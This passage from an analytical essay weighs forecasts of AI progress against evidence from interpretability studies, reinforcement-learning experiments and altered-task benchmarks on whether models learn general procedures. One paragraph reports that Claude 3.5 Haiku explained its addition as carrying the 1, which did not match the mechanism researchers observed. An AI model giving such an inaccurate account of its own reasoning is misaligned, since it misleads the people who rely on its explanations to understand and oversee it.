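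The other predictions on the 2022 list have a mixed record. Branwen expected that models would learn continuously once developers trained them online. In 2025 he still thought research supported this, but nobody was using it in practice. He had also expected the largest vision models to become robust to images designed to fool them, but this remained unproven. He suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement, and mathematical results in 2026 support that guess.

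The strong form of his hypothesis, that simply training ever larger networks would be enough, is harder to defend. Laboratories reached current capabilities by combining larger networks with reinforcement learning, trained chains of thought and the expensive, specialised data that Ng describes, so their progress does not show that size alone would have been enough. But none of these additions required abandoning the transformer, so Branwen has been closer to right than people who expected the whole approach to fail.

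### Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), described the essay as a synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley, which is a reason not to treat it as independent of what people at the laboratories already believed.

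Aschenbrenner counted orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Computing power for the largest models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms were adding about the same again. Over the four years after GPT-4, those rates would give a 10,000-fold increase. His best guess was 100,000-fold, within a range of 1,000 to a million, so he expected spending to grow or algorithms to improve faster than the trend. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken models from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student, so he expected another step of similar size.

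His argument relies on the general-procedure view when it turns to what he called unhobbling, the removal of obvious obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He believed that models build rich internal representations, including models of the world, in order to predict text, and that predicting random web pages wastes them. On the heuristics view, models have much less unused ability, so better tools would make a collection of narrow rules more convenient to use but would hardly turn it into a researcher.

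One obstacle was that models could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to plan and correct their own errors over much longer stretches. He extrapolated from the board game Hex, where about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computing during play could replace one order of magnitude during training. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times as much thinking would match the effect of about 1,000 times as much pretraining. OpenAI released o1-preview three months later.

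Aschenbrenner also explained how he might be wrong. Developers were running out of internet text, and he saw a very real chance that this would stall progress. He compared pretraining to skimming a mathematics textbook, and guessed that laboratories would find a way for models to study the material properly, by working through problems and learning from failed attempts.

His narrower predictions have held up well. When he wrote, Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and he expected the benchmark to fall within a generation or two. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports later scores of 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) used Claude to grade his main predictions on the evidence up to March 2026. Investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of forecast and benchmark scores broadly matched it, but the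 predicted AI coworker that a company could drop into a job had not arrived. These grades deserve some caution because a language model assigned them.

The same review rated AGI by 2027 as unresolved. It had looked implausible six months earlier, but gains in software engineering made it credible again. A rating that can change so much in half a year carries little weight, and about a year of Aschenbrenner's window remains. His correct forecasts about inputs are also little evidence of what models learn, because companies can buy chips on schedule whichever view is correct.

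### From 65% to 80%

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, posted under the name eggsyntax, was partly a response to Aschenbrenner. It relied on three pieces of evidence against general reasoning by LLMs: block-rearranging puzzles, scheduling problems, and Chollet's ARC. In November 2024 eggsyntax revised five estimates.

| Event | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving on block puzzles and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% |
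| Language models alone reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation, with Python and a simple loop, reaches 85% on ARC | 60% | 75% |
| The generation after that does so | 75% | 90% |
| The current architecture, with tools, becomes able to do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

The three pieces of evidence did not weaken equally. The scheduling paper was weak evidence from the start, because a commenter had found so many errors in it. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* reports that o1-preview scored 21.2% on ARC and GPT-4o scored 9%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model of o1-preview's kind, had also reached 21%. The argument therefore depends mostly on the block puzzles, especially a version with disguised wording. Earlier models had almost always failed that version, and o1-preview solved it about half the time.

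Whether this justified a rise of 15 points depends on two numbers that eggsyntax never gave: the chance of original AI research if models learn general procedures, and the chance if they do not. Suppose these were 90% and 30%. A forecast of 65% then implies a 58% probability that models learn general procedures, and a forecast of 80% implies 83%. The odds rise from 1.4 to 5, so the new results would have to be about 3.6 times as likely if models learn general procedures as if they do not. If the two chances were 85% and 50%, the results would have to be 8 times as likely.

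A factor of 3 or 4 seems fair for the disguised puzzles, since familiar wording could no longer prompt a remembered answer. A factor of 8 seems too high for one model on one family of puzzles, especially since OpenAI had disclosed little about o1's training, which might have included similar problems. Modest gains in reliability can also produce a sharp rise in scores on long puzzles. The June post reports a similar argument from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 15-step task 46% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it 86% of the time.

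So the update was in the right direction, and its size was defensible for someone who thought, as eggsyntax did, that research depends heavily on general reasoning, though it was probably near the upper end of what the evidence supported. In the update's favor, eggsyntax had written in the June post that ARC and the next generation of models would be highly informative. Eggsyntax also conceded that o1-preview used far more computing power per answer than earlier models, which makes the comparison uneven, but replied that companies will gladly pay for more computing when the task is AI research. That is a good answer for a forecast about research, but it doesn't show how o1-preview solved the puzzles.

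In a review 18 months after the first post, eggsyntax still thought the question mattered for timelines and saw some remaining uncertainty, but considered the evidence for general reasoning significantly stronger. Nearly all the specific failures cited in June 2024 had disappeared from the best models within four months, and Gemini 3 Deep Think had since passed 85% on the original ARC with little notice. Eggsyntax accused well-known skeptics of moving the goalposts. In eggsyntax's own experiments, models could work out the laws of small invented scientific domains, but only up to a certain complexity and not very reliably.

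*General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax's undated introduction to the series, treats the question as answered. It gives a probability of 85% for language models contributing meaningfully to AI research and 80% for AGI, assuming in both cases that no shortage of data or computing power interferes. "Contributing meaningfully" is an easier standard than original research, so the step from 80% to 85% is not a further rise in confidence.

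### Carlini's wide margins

Carlini changed his mind more than eggsyntax did and ended up less certain. From about 2018 to 2021 he thought language models were toys with no practical use, and he still thought so after GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. He was fairly sure that next-word prediction could not keep a text coherent for more than a few paragraphs or give a model any internal picture of the world. By March 2025 he was using language models heavily in his own work.

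Physics explains why a tower cannot reach the moon, but he argued that no comparable law explains why a language model must fail at a given task. Models had already passed limits that he and others had proposed. He asked anyone who believes in a limit to write down in advance what result would prove them wrong. The last barrier he could think of was producing new knowledge, but he found this hard to define because much new research, including some of his own, applies old ideas from one field to another.

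He still believed that something fundamental would eventually get in the way, but admitted that he had no idea what. He would not have been surprised if, within three to five years, models either outperformed experts at most economically useful mental work or merely became cheaper and somewhat better. He thought something in between was more likely than either. He was due to join Anthropic the following week, which may have influenced his view, though a new recruit has little obvious reason to stress that the company's product might plateau.

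Carlini's main example of a plateau is the American space program. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then halved within five more. The rockets worked, but nobody has walked on the moon since 1972 because the money ran out. He saw a possible early sign of a similar plateau in GPT-4.5, which cost much more than its predecessor and was only slightly better, but the slowdown did not last. Most of the other obstacles he lists, such as a lack of funding, data or computing power, could stop progress even if models had learned perfectly general procedures. A forecaster certain of the general-procedure view would therefore still need fairly wide margins of error on the date.

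## What circuits and reinforcement learning show about what models learn

Branwen, Carlini and their critics argued mostly from what models could do and what training should favor. Researchers can also examine a model's internals to check which computation produces an answer. They have done this most thoroughly for addition, where two teams studied some of the same models and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

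### How researchers find a circuit

In each layer of a transformer, attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. A circuit is a small set of these heads and neurons that accounts for most of the model's performance on one task.

The main way to find a circuit is activation patching. Suppose a model correctly completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. A researcher runs the model on another prompt, "21 + 17 =", and saves the activity of every component. The researcher then reruns the first prompt with the saved activity swapped in for one component, such as a single attention head. If the model still answers 158, that head hardly matters. If probability moves from 158 toward 38, the answer depends on that head's activity. Repeating the swap for every component shows which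 ones matter.

A related method, ablation, sets a component's activity to zero or to its average over many prompts. To check a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Both methods are experiments, so they can rule out a neuron that tracks the size of an answer without affecting it, but they only show which components matter on the prompts tested.

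### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues applied these methods to Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, four open models that they had not tuned for arithmetic. Each prompt was an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division problem with two whole numbers, and every number was small enough to be a single token. They looked for circuits using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

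In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads (six for most operations, 20 for multiplication) copied the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. From layer 16 onward, MLPs produced the answer there. The researchers scored the circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Each term measures how strongly the model supports the correct answer when only the named parts work normally and averages replace the rest. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96. It stayed high even with only about 200 neurons, roughly 1.5% of the total, kept in each of the later layers. Most of these neurons followed a recognisable rule.

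| Type of heuristic | When the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers or the result lies in an interval, such as a result between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | One of the numbers or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as an even first number |
| Digit pattern | The digits fit a template, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same; in subtraction, some of these neurons promote the answer 0 |
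| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) |

A neuron counted as an example of a rule if the rule applied to at least about 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. Removing all the neurons that matched a given rule lowered accuracy on the prompts where it applied from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall further partly because each answer relies on neurons for several rules at once. In Pythia-6.9B, removing just 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules applied to the prompt, brought accuracy close to zero.

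The analysis of the model's mistakes fits the usual heuristics account less well. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support. If the model failed because it lacked rules, fewer should have applied. Within this range of numbers, then, errors look more like the result of weak support from existing rules than of missing rules.

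Pythia's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, so the researchers could also see when the heuristics appeared. The earliest copy they studied, from step 23,000 of 143,000, was the first that was good at arithmetic, and heuristics already produced most of its correct answers. On average, the heuristics that lasted to the end of training accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution in the intermediate copies. The researchers found no earlier mechanism that the heuristics had replaced, and nothing like grokking, the late switch from memorised answers to a procedure. They caution that they chose the types of heuristic by eye, and that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

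### Addition on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that these models represent a number roughly as a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. The line gives the number's approximate size. On a circle of period *T*, the number *a* has the coordinates

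cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)

so it returns to the same place every *T* numbers. The important periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Adding on a circle means turning by one number and then by the other, as on a clock face. On the circle of period 10, adding 36 and 59 is a turn of six tenths of the way round followed by another nine tenths. The total, 15 tenths, is the same position as five tenths, so the sum ends in 5. The circle of period 2 shows that the sum is odd, and the circle of period 100 gives 95.

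To test this account, they replaced a number's real activity in GPT-J with values calculated from the helix formula. This restored the correct answer about 86% as strongly as the real activity did. They saw this as striking evidence that training on ordinary text produces mathematical algorithms. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two angles, and they acknowledge that this "Clock" algorithm may be one of several methods a model uses.

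*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, does addition. The researchers traced 36 + 59 through a simplified copy of the model built from features, units of activity that often match a concept people can name. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. A parallel path used the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, which did not match what they had seen it do. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases may not be typical.

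### How far the accounts conflict

The three accounts can mostly describe the same mechanism at different levels. A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 is a heuristic on its own, but together with other neurons of the same period it marks one position on a circle. The range heuristics and Claude's "near 92" path serve much the same function as the helix's line. However, Nikankin and colleagues argue that the circles are only part of the mechanism. The helix formula also worked less well for division and multiplication than for addition.

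In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) linked individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to the circular representation of numbers. They found 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that fell into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow pointing at the right place on the circle. Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while keeping them and removing the rest of that layer's MLP cut it only to 86%.

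The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied activity from "6 + 8 =" into a different question about months, the model tended to answer February. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language companion to the paper, attributes this sharing to the limited number of parameters available in training. Branwen similarly argues that general procedures save capacity, and this shared mechanism was found in a real language model.

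Claude 3.5 Haiku also reuses its addition features outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 active when the model was predicting the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Replacing that feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998.

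The shared adder in Llama is still not a general procedure for addition, which would have to work for numbers of any size. All six periods divide evenly into 100, so the circles together repeat every 100 numbers, and 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues saw a sign of this when they transplanted activity from a month question into a plain sum and the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14. To get the hundreds right, the model needs something else, such as the range rules.

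So the adder works well on new subject matter but poorly on larger numbers. Handling new subject matter probably matters more for forecasts about research, and in that respect these results modestly favor the general-procedure view. But the evidence comes from small or older models and from a skill that ordinary text constantly requires.

A model can also combine a reliable mechanism with an unreliable one in a single task. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered month questions perfectly when the internal sum was 12 or less, but got only 36.3% right over all sums up to 96. Feucht and colleagues found that the model had often added correctly even when its answer was wrong. When they transplanted its activity from questions it got wrong into a plain addition problem, the correct total appeared 63% of the time. For example, when asked which month is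 twenty months after October, the model reached 30 but failed to convert it to a month.

Evidence outside arithmetic is also mixed. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave four open models true-or-false problems based on 11 rules of logic. The models used the stated facts mainly in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order held even when the prompt put the expression before the facts, so it does not just follow the order of the text. But the analysis covered only problems that a model had solved in both an original and an altered version. Two of the models were right on only 60% to 67% of the original problems, where guessing would give 50%, so some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

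*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes experiments that separate reasoning from shortcuts. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first identify Texas internally, or it can go straight from Dallas to Austin because the two often appear together. In one study it cites, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed questions open to such shortcuts. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used both routes on the Dallas question. When they replaced the model's internal Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento.

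### One pass and many steps

All of these circuit studies looked at a single pass through the network, in which the model produces its next token without writing down intermediate steps. A result about one pass is only weak evidence of what the same model can do over many. In column addition, the hardest single step is 9 + 9 + 1, well within the range a bag of heuristics can handle. If a model writes down each digit and carry, narrow rules can perform every step of a procedure that works for numbers of any length. Both views could then be right, the heuristics view about each pass and the general-procedure view about the whole written calculation.

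A model that writes out its steps still has to keep track of where it is. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads that attend to the last step the model wrote and use it to produce the next. They also report that, across 20 benchmarks, writing out steps helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic, and that on a set of block-stacking puzzles, showing a model worked examples helped only when the examples closely matched the test. Even then, the benefit soon faded as the puzzles became more complex. These experiments used prompting, so they are weaker evidence about models that developers have since trained to reason at length.

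To add two 100-digit numbers, a model that can run code needs only to recognise that the problem calls for addition and write a short program. The circuit studies explain that recognition least. Lindsey and colleagues traced the arithmetic behind the *Polymer* citation but did not explain how the model works out that a citation calls for addition.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

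Models that write long solutions have usually been trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the dispute over o1, a commenter raised doubts about this method, suggesting that reward mostly improves how a model uses abilities it already has.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

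pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

When *p* is 1%, a model nearly always fails on its first attempt but has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises *p* to 50% greatly improves the ordinary score, even though the model could already usually solve the problem within 256 attempts. If the same training lowers *p* on another problem from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of solving that one within 256 attempts falls to about 2.5%.

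Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL) in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The mathematics models included LLaMA-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with up to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, in one case by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL training had made existing solutions easier to reach but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range.

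A model that gets many attempts at a problem can solve it by luck. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right at least once in 256 tries about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the GSM8K results, but the AIME sample is too small to show much about the hardest problems.

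The training method itself offers a reason for the result. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain it for GRPO, a widely used algorithm. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each one gets a reward of 1 or 0. Training strengthens or weakens an attempt according to

advantage = (its reward − group average) / (spread of rewards + a small constant)

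If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from those rewards. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will still fail all eight attempts in a group about 92% of the time, so models learn least from the problems that would extend their abilities.

Cai and colleagues tried to get around this by adding a small amount of teaching to reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose an average of 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This result partly supports both views. The models needed outside examples, as the heuristics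 view would predict, but a few dozen examples improved results on test problems that were not among them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning may also add more than average scores show. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including on a benchmark held out of training. Others that it had once solved were no longer solved, and such losses can keep the average flat or lower it despite real gains. Some of the gains may be chance, because a model with a 0.2% success rate would miss a problem in all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Restricting the updates to problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

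The dispute was still open in November 2026, according to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026). The paper found that hard problems expanded the range of what a model could solve the most but added little to its average score. It also cites earlier work in which prolonged training extended a model's range in unfamiliar areas where the base model had struggled. Its own measurements showed little change in the models' internal features. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that the training changes a model's final choice of output but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

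Small internal changes can still make a large practical difference because, as Douglas and Bricken argued, gains in reliability compound over a long solution. If reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy on each of 20 steps from 50% to 99%, the model would go from completing the solution about once in a million attempts to completing it 82% of the time, without learning any new steps. The base model could have produced the solution, so by a strict definition it already had the ability, but nobody could have used it, and 256 attempts would almost certainly not have revealed it. Much human research also consists of new combinations of old steps, as Carlini said of his own.

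For this reason, Yue and colleagues' result should lower a forecast less than its headline suggests. It is good evidence that short training runs on small open models mostly made existing solutions more reliable, but weaker evidence about the much larger runs at leading laboratories. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and called for larger-scale training and more interaction with an environment.

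Forecasters should worry more about whether what a model learns from reward carries over to different tasks. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) used artificial tasks designed to reveal which strategy a model was following. Training could teach the model the intended strategy on familiar tasks, yet the model could still fall back on a brittle one when tasks were harder and unfamiliar. This was not simply because the base model was incapable, or because the trained model had been cheating on the familiar tasks. So even when a model reaches a correct answer by the right method, that may be a poor guide to how it will handle a different task.

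### Predicting failures from internal activity

If researchers could tell from a model's internals which problems it would still solve after they were altered, forecasters could predict its failures before they happened. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) presents a competition to make such predictions. Entrants receive a model and an olympiad-level mathematics problem that it has solved, and must predict whether it will also solve altered versions. The organisers wrote a symbolic solution for each problem so that they could change the numbers and generate as many variants as they need. They built on attempts to identify generalisation from a model's circuits (Huang and colleagues, 2025) and from its attention patterns (Li and colleagues, 2025).

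The organisers' first results show that the task is hard. They tested two simple methods on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier that used the model's internal activity at the end of the problem reached 58.4% (±7.5 points), barely distinguishable from chance. One that used signs of the model's confidence during its chain of thought reached 69.2% (±10.1 points), but it detected only how confident the model was and did not identify a mechanism.

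Knowing a mechanism in detail can make predictions more precise. Someone who knew that Llama's adder repeats every 100 numbers could have predicted that it would confuse 14 with 114. But mapping that adder took a whole study, and no comparable map exists of how a model designs an experiment. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they work may widen as models grow.

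For now, internal evidence of this kind justifies only small updates. If the confidence method is equally accurate on robust and brittle answers, it is about 2.2 times as likely to label a robust answer "robust" as it is a brittle one. That label would raise a 50% probability that an answer is robust to about 69%. For the classifier that reads internal activity directly, the factor is 1.4, which would raise the probability to 58%. Both figures apply to single answers from one small model, and neither method has been shown to predict how a model will handle a kind of problem that is new to it.

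## Tests that alter a familiar task

Researchers can also look for general procedures without examining a model's internals, by giving it counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one rule changed. A remembered answer no longer works, but a general procedure needs only a small adjustment. For example, 47 + 35 is 82 in base 10. In base 9, a column carries at 9 instead of 10, so 7 + 5 leaves 3 and carries 1, and the answer is 83. Anyone who understands column addition only has to change the number at which a column carries, while memorized rules about base-10 sums are of little use.

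The change also has to alter the correct answers to the specific problems tested. The sum 42 + 34 is 76 in both base 9 and base 10 because neither column adds up to 9 or more, so a model that ignored the instruction to use base 9 would still get it right.

### Eleven altered tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) set out this method for language models in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They treat a task as a function *f*(*w*, *x*), where *x* is the input and *w* is the set of conditions people normally assume, such as the number base or the starting position in chess. Ordinary tests use new values of *x*. Wu and colleagues instead changed *w* in 11 tasks and compared the scores. They also checked whether a model understood each new condition by asking it a much simpler question, such as which number follows a given number in base 9.

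These are some of the results for GPT-4, the strongest of their four models, when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predict the output of a Python program | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
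| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Give the positions of objects on a map | Map turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |

Half the chess openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 did barely better than that, although it could always name the new squares of the knights and bishops. Wu and colleagues concluded that models have some ability that carries over to altered tasks, since most scores on those tasks beat guessing, but that they often rely on narrow procedures that do not carry over. Models that did better on the usual version of a task also tended to do better on the altered one, so ordinary benchmarks still give some indication of how models will do on altered tasks. The map task is an exception. PaLM-2, a weaker model on most of the tasks, scored 84% on the usual map and 91% on the turned one.

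### When the altered task is simply harder

A model may do worse on the altered version of a task because it relied on recall, or only because the altered version is harder. Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Base 11 has one more digit to keep track of than base 10, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. In another of their tasks, a model had to name a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step to the original task.

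People would also do worse on altered tasks, at least at first. Most adults would probably make mistakes adding in base 9 in their heads, but nobody would conclude that they cannot add. Wu and colleagues expect that people would recover given ample time to reason and revise. Settling that hypothesis would require human scores on the same tasks.

GPT-4's addition scores in different bases help to separate difficulty from familiarity as explanations. If difficulty drove the scores, GPT-4 should do better in base 9 than in base 16, which needs six extra digits. But it got 74.0% of two-digit sums right in base 16 and only 38.6% in base 9. Programmers use base 16 all the time and hardly anyone uses base 9, so familiarity is the better explanation.

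Worked examples then removed most of the gap. With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 88.4% in base 9, against 99.9% in base 10. In base 8, a single example raised it from 60.2% to 97.3%. Base 9 has 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so 16 examples could hardly have taught GPT-4 a new set of narrow rules. It presumably had most of the procedure already and needed help to apply it. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the remaining gap, because the gains were levelling off by the sixteenth example.

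### Block puzzles in disguise

In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle, a model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. A disguised version keeps every rule but replaces the meaningful names with unrelated words. A conventional planning program ignores the names, so it would need the same number of steps for either version. A person would find the disguised version harder, because a word like "stack" reminds them how blocks behave.

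Before OpenAI's o1-preview, no model had scored above 57.6% on the plain puzzles or 4.3% on the disguised ones. o1-preview scored 97.8% on the plain puzzles and 52.8% on the disguised ones. These results did the most to change eggsyntax's mind in November 2024.

How much o1-preview narrowed the gap depends on the measure. In percentage points, the gap shrank only from about 53 to 45. But the odds of solving a puzzle rose by a similar factor on both versions, to about 33 times the earlier record on the plain puzzles and 25 times on the disguised ones. Percentage points are misleading here because the plain score had nearly reached its ceiling. For a forecast, the score on the disguised puzzles matters more than its distance from the plain score, and it rose from almost nothing to about half in one generation of models.

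Those scores are two years old, and the disguised puzzles have been public for longer. A perfect score from a 2026 model would be weaker evidence than o1-preview's 52.8% was, because developers have had time to train on this disguise or similar ones.

### Eighty problems in very rare languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026) applied the same idea to programming in *EsoLang-Bench*. They wrote 80 short problems, ranging from adding two integers to counting how many pairs in a list are out of order, and asked models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which people design mostly for amusement. Brainfuck has eight commands that operate on a tape of memory cells. A Befunge-98 program runs across a two-dimensional grid. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, a Shakespeare program reads like a play, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions. All five can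 express any computation that Python can. In May 2026, the code-hosting site GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the five rare languages, the highest score was 11.2%, or nine problems, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. No model solved a problem outside the easiest quarter of the set in any of these five languages. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

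GPT-5.4 failed in different ways in different languages. In the three rarest, 70% to 100% of its programs had syntax errors and never ran. Its Whitespace programs, for instance, contained visible characters. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid, and it typically identified the right algorithm but made mistakes translating it into the language, such as miscounting its position on the tape.

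Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse mainly to scarce training data. They argue that difficulty alone cannot explain scores near zero, because models have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries. This argument is not very convincing, because an olympiad problem is hard in a different way from Brainfuck, and they themselves describe the languages as hard by design. In a later experiment, a working Brainfuck program to add two integers ran to 24,500 characters, while Python needs about one line. They acknowledge that a clean test would require an invented language of matched complexity and control over how often models saw it in training.

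### The same problems with tools

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) gave the same 80 problems to coding agents. Each agent worked through the whole set in one session, kept its files from one problem to the next, and could run its code as often as it liked. It could submit up to three times per problem against six hidden tests, and was told only how many tests it had passed. In the earlier study, a model had no files or tools and got at most five rounds of feedback on a program. The researchers dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

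Both studies tested GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI. The columns for tests without tools show the best score from the five prompting methods.

| Language | GPT-5.4 without tools | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5 without tools | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
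| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4's large jump therefore came from a change in working conditions, not from progress between model generations. But those conditions were not enough by themselves, since they helped Kimi K2.5 appreciably only in Whitespace. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real Python projects, the two models score almost the same, 78.2% and 76.8%. Each of the two main views might be roughly right about a different model.

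The other agents fell in between, with Claude Opus 4.6 averaging 86.9% across the four languages, Sonnet 4.6 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5% and Haiku 4.5 24.7%.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 often wrote a Python program to generate the code instead of writing it directly. They ran the generated code and repaired the Python when something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and their prompts had not suggested it. On the problem of adding two integers, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a generator that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six hidden tests. When the researchers banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems GPT-5.4 solved fell from 79 to 29 out of 80, and the number Opus solved fell from 64 to 27.

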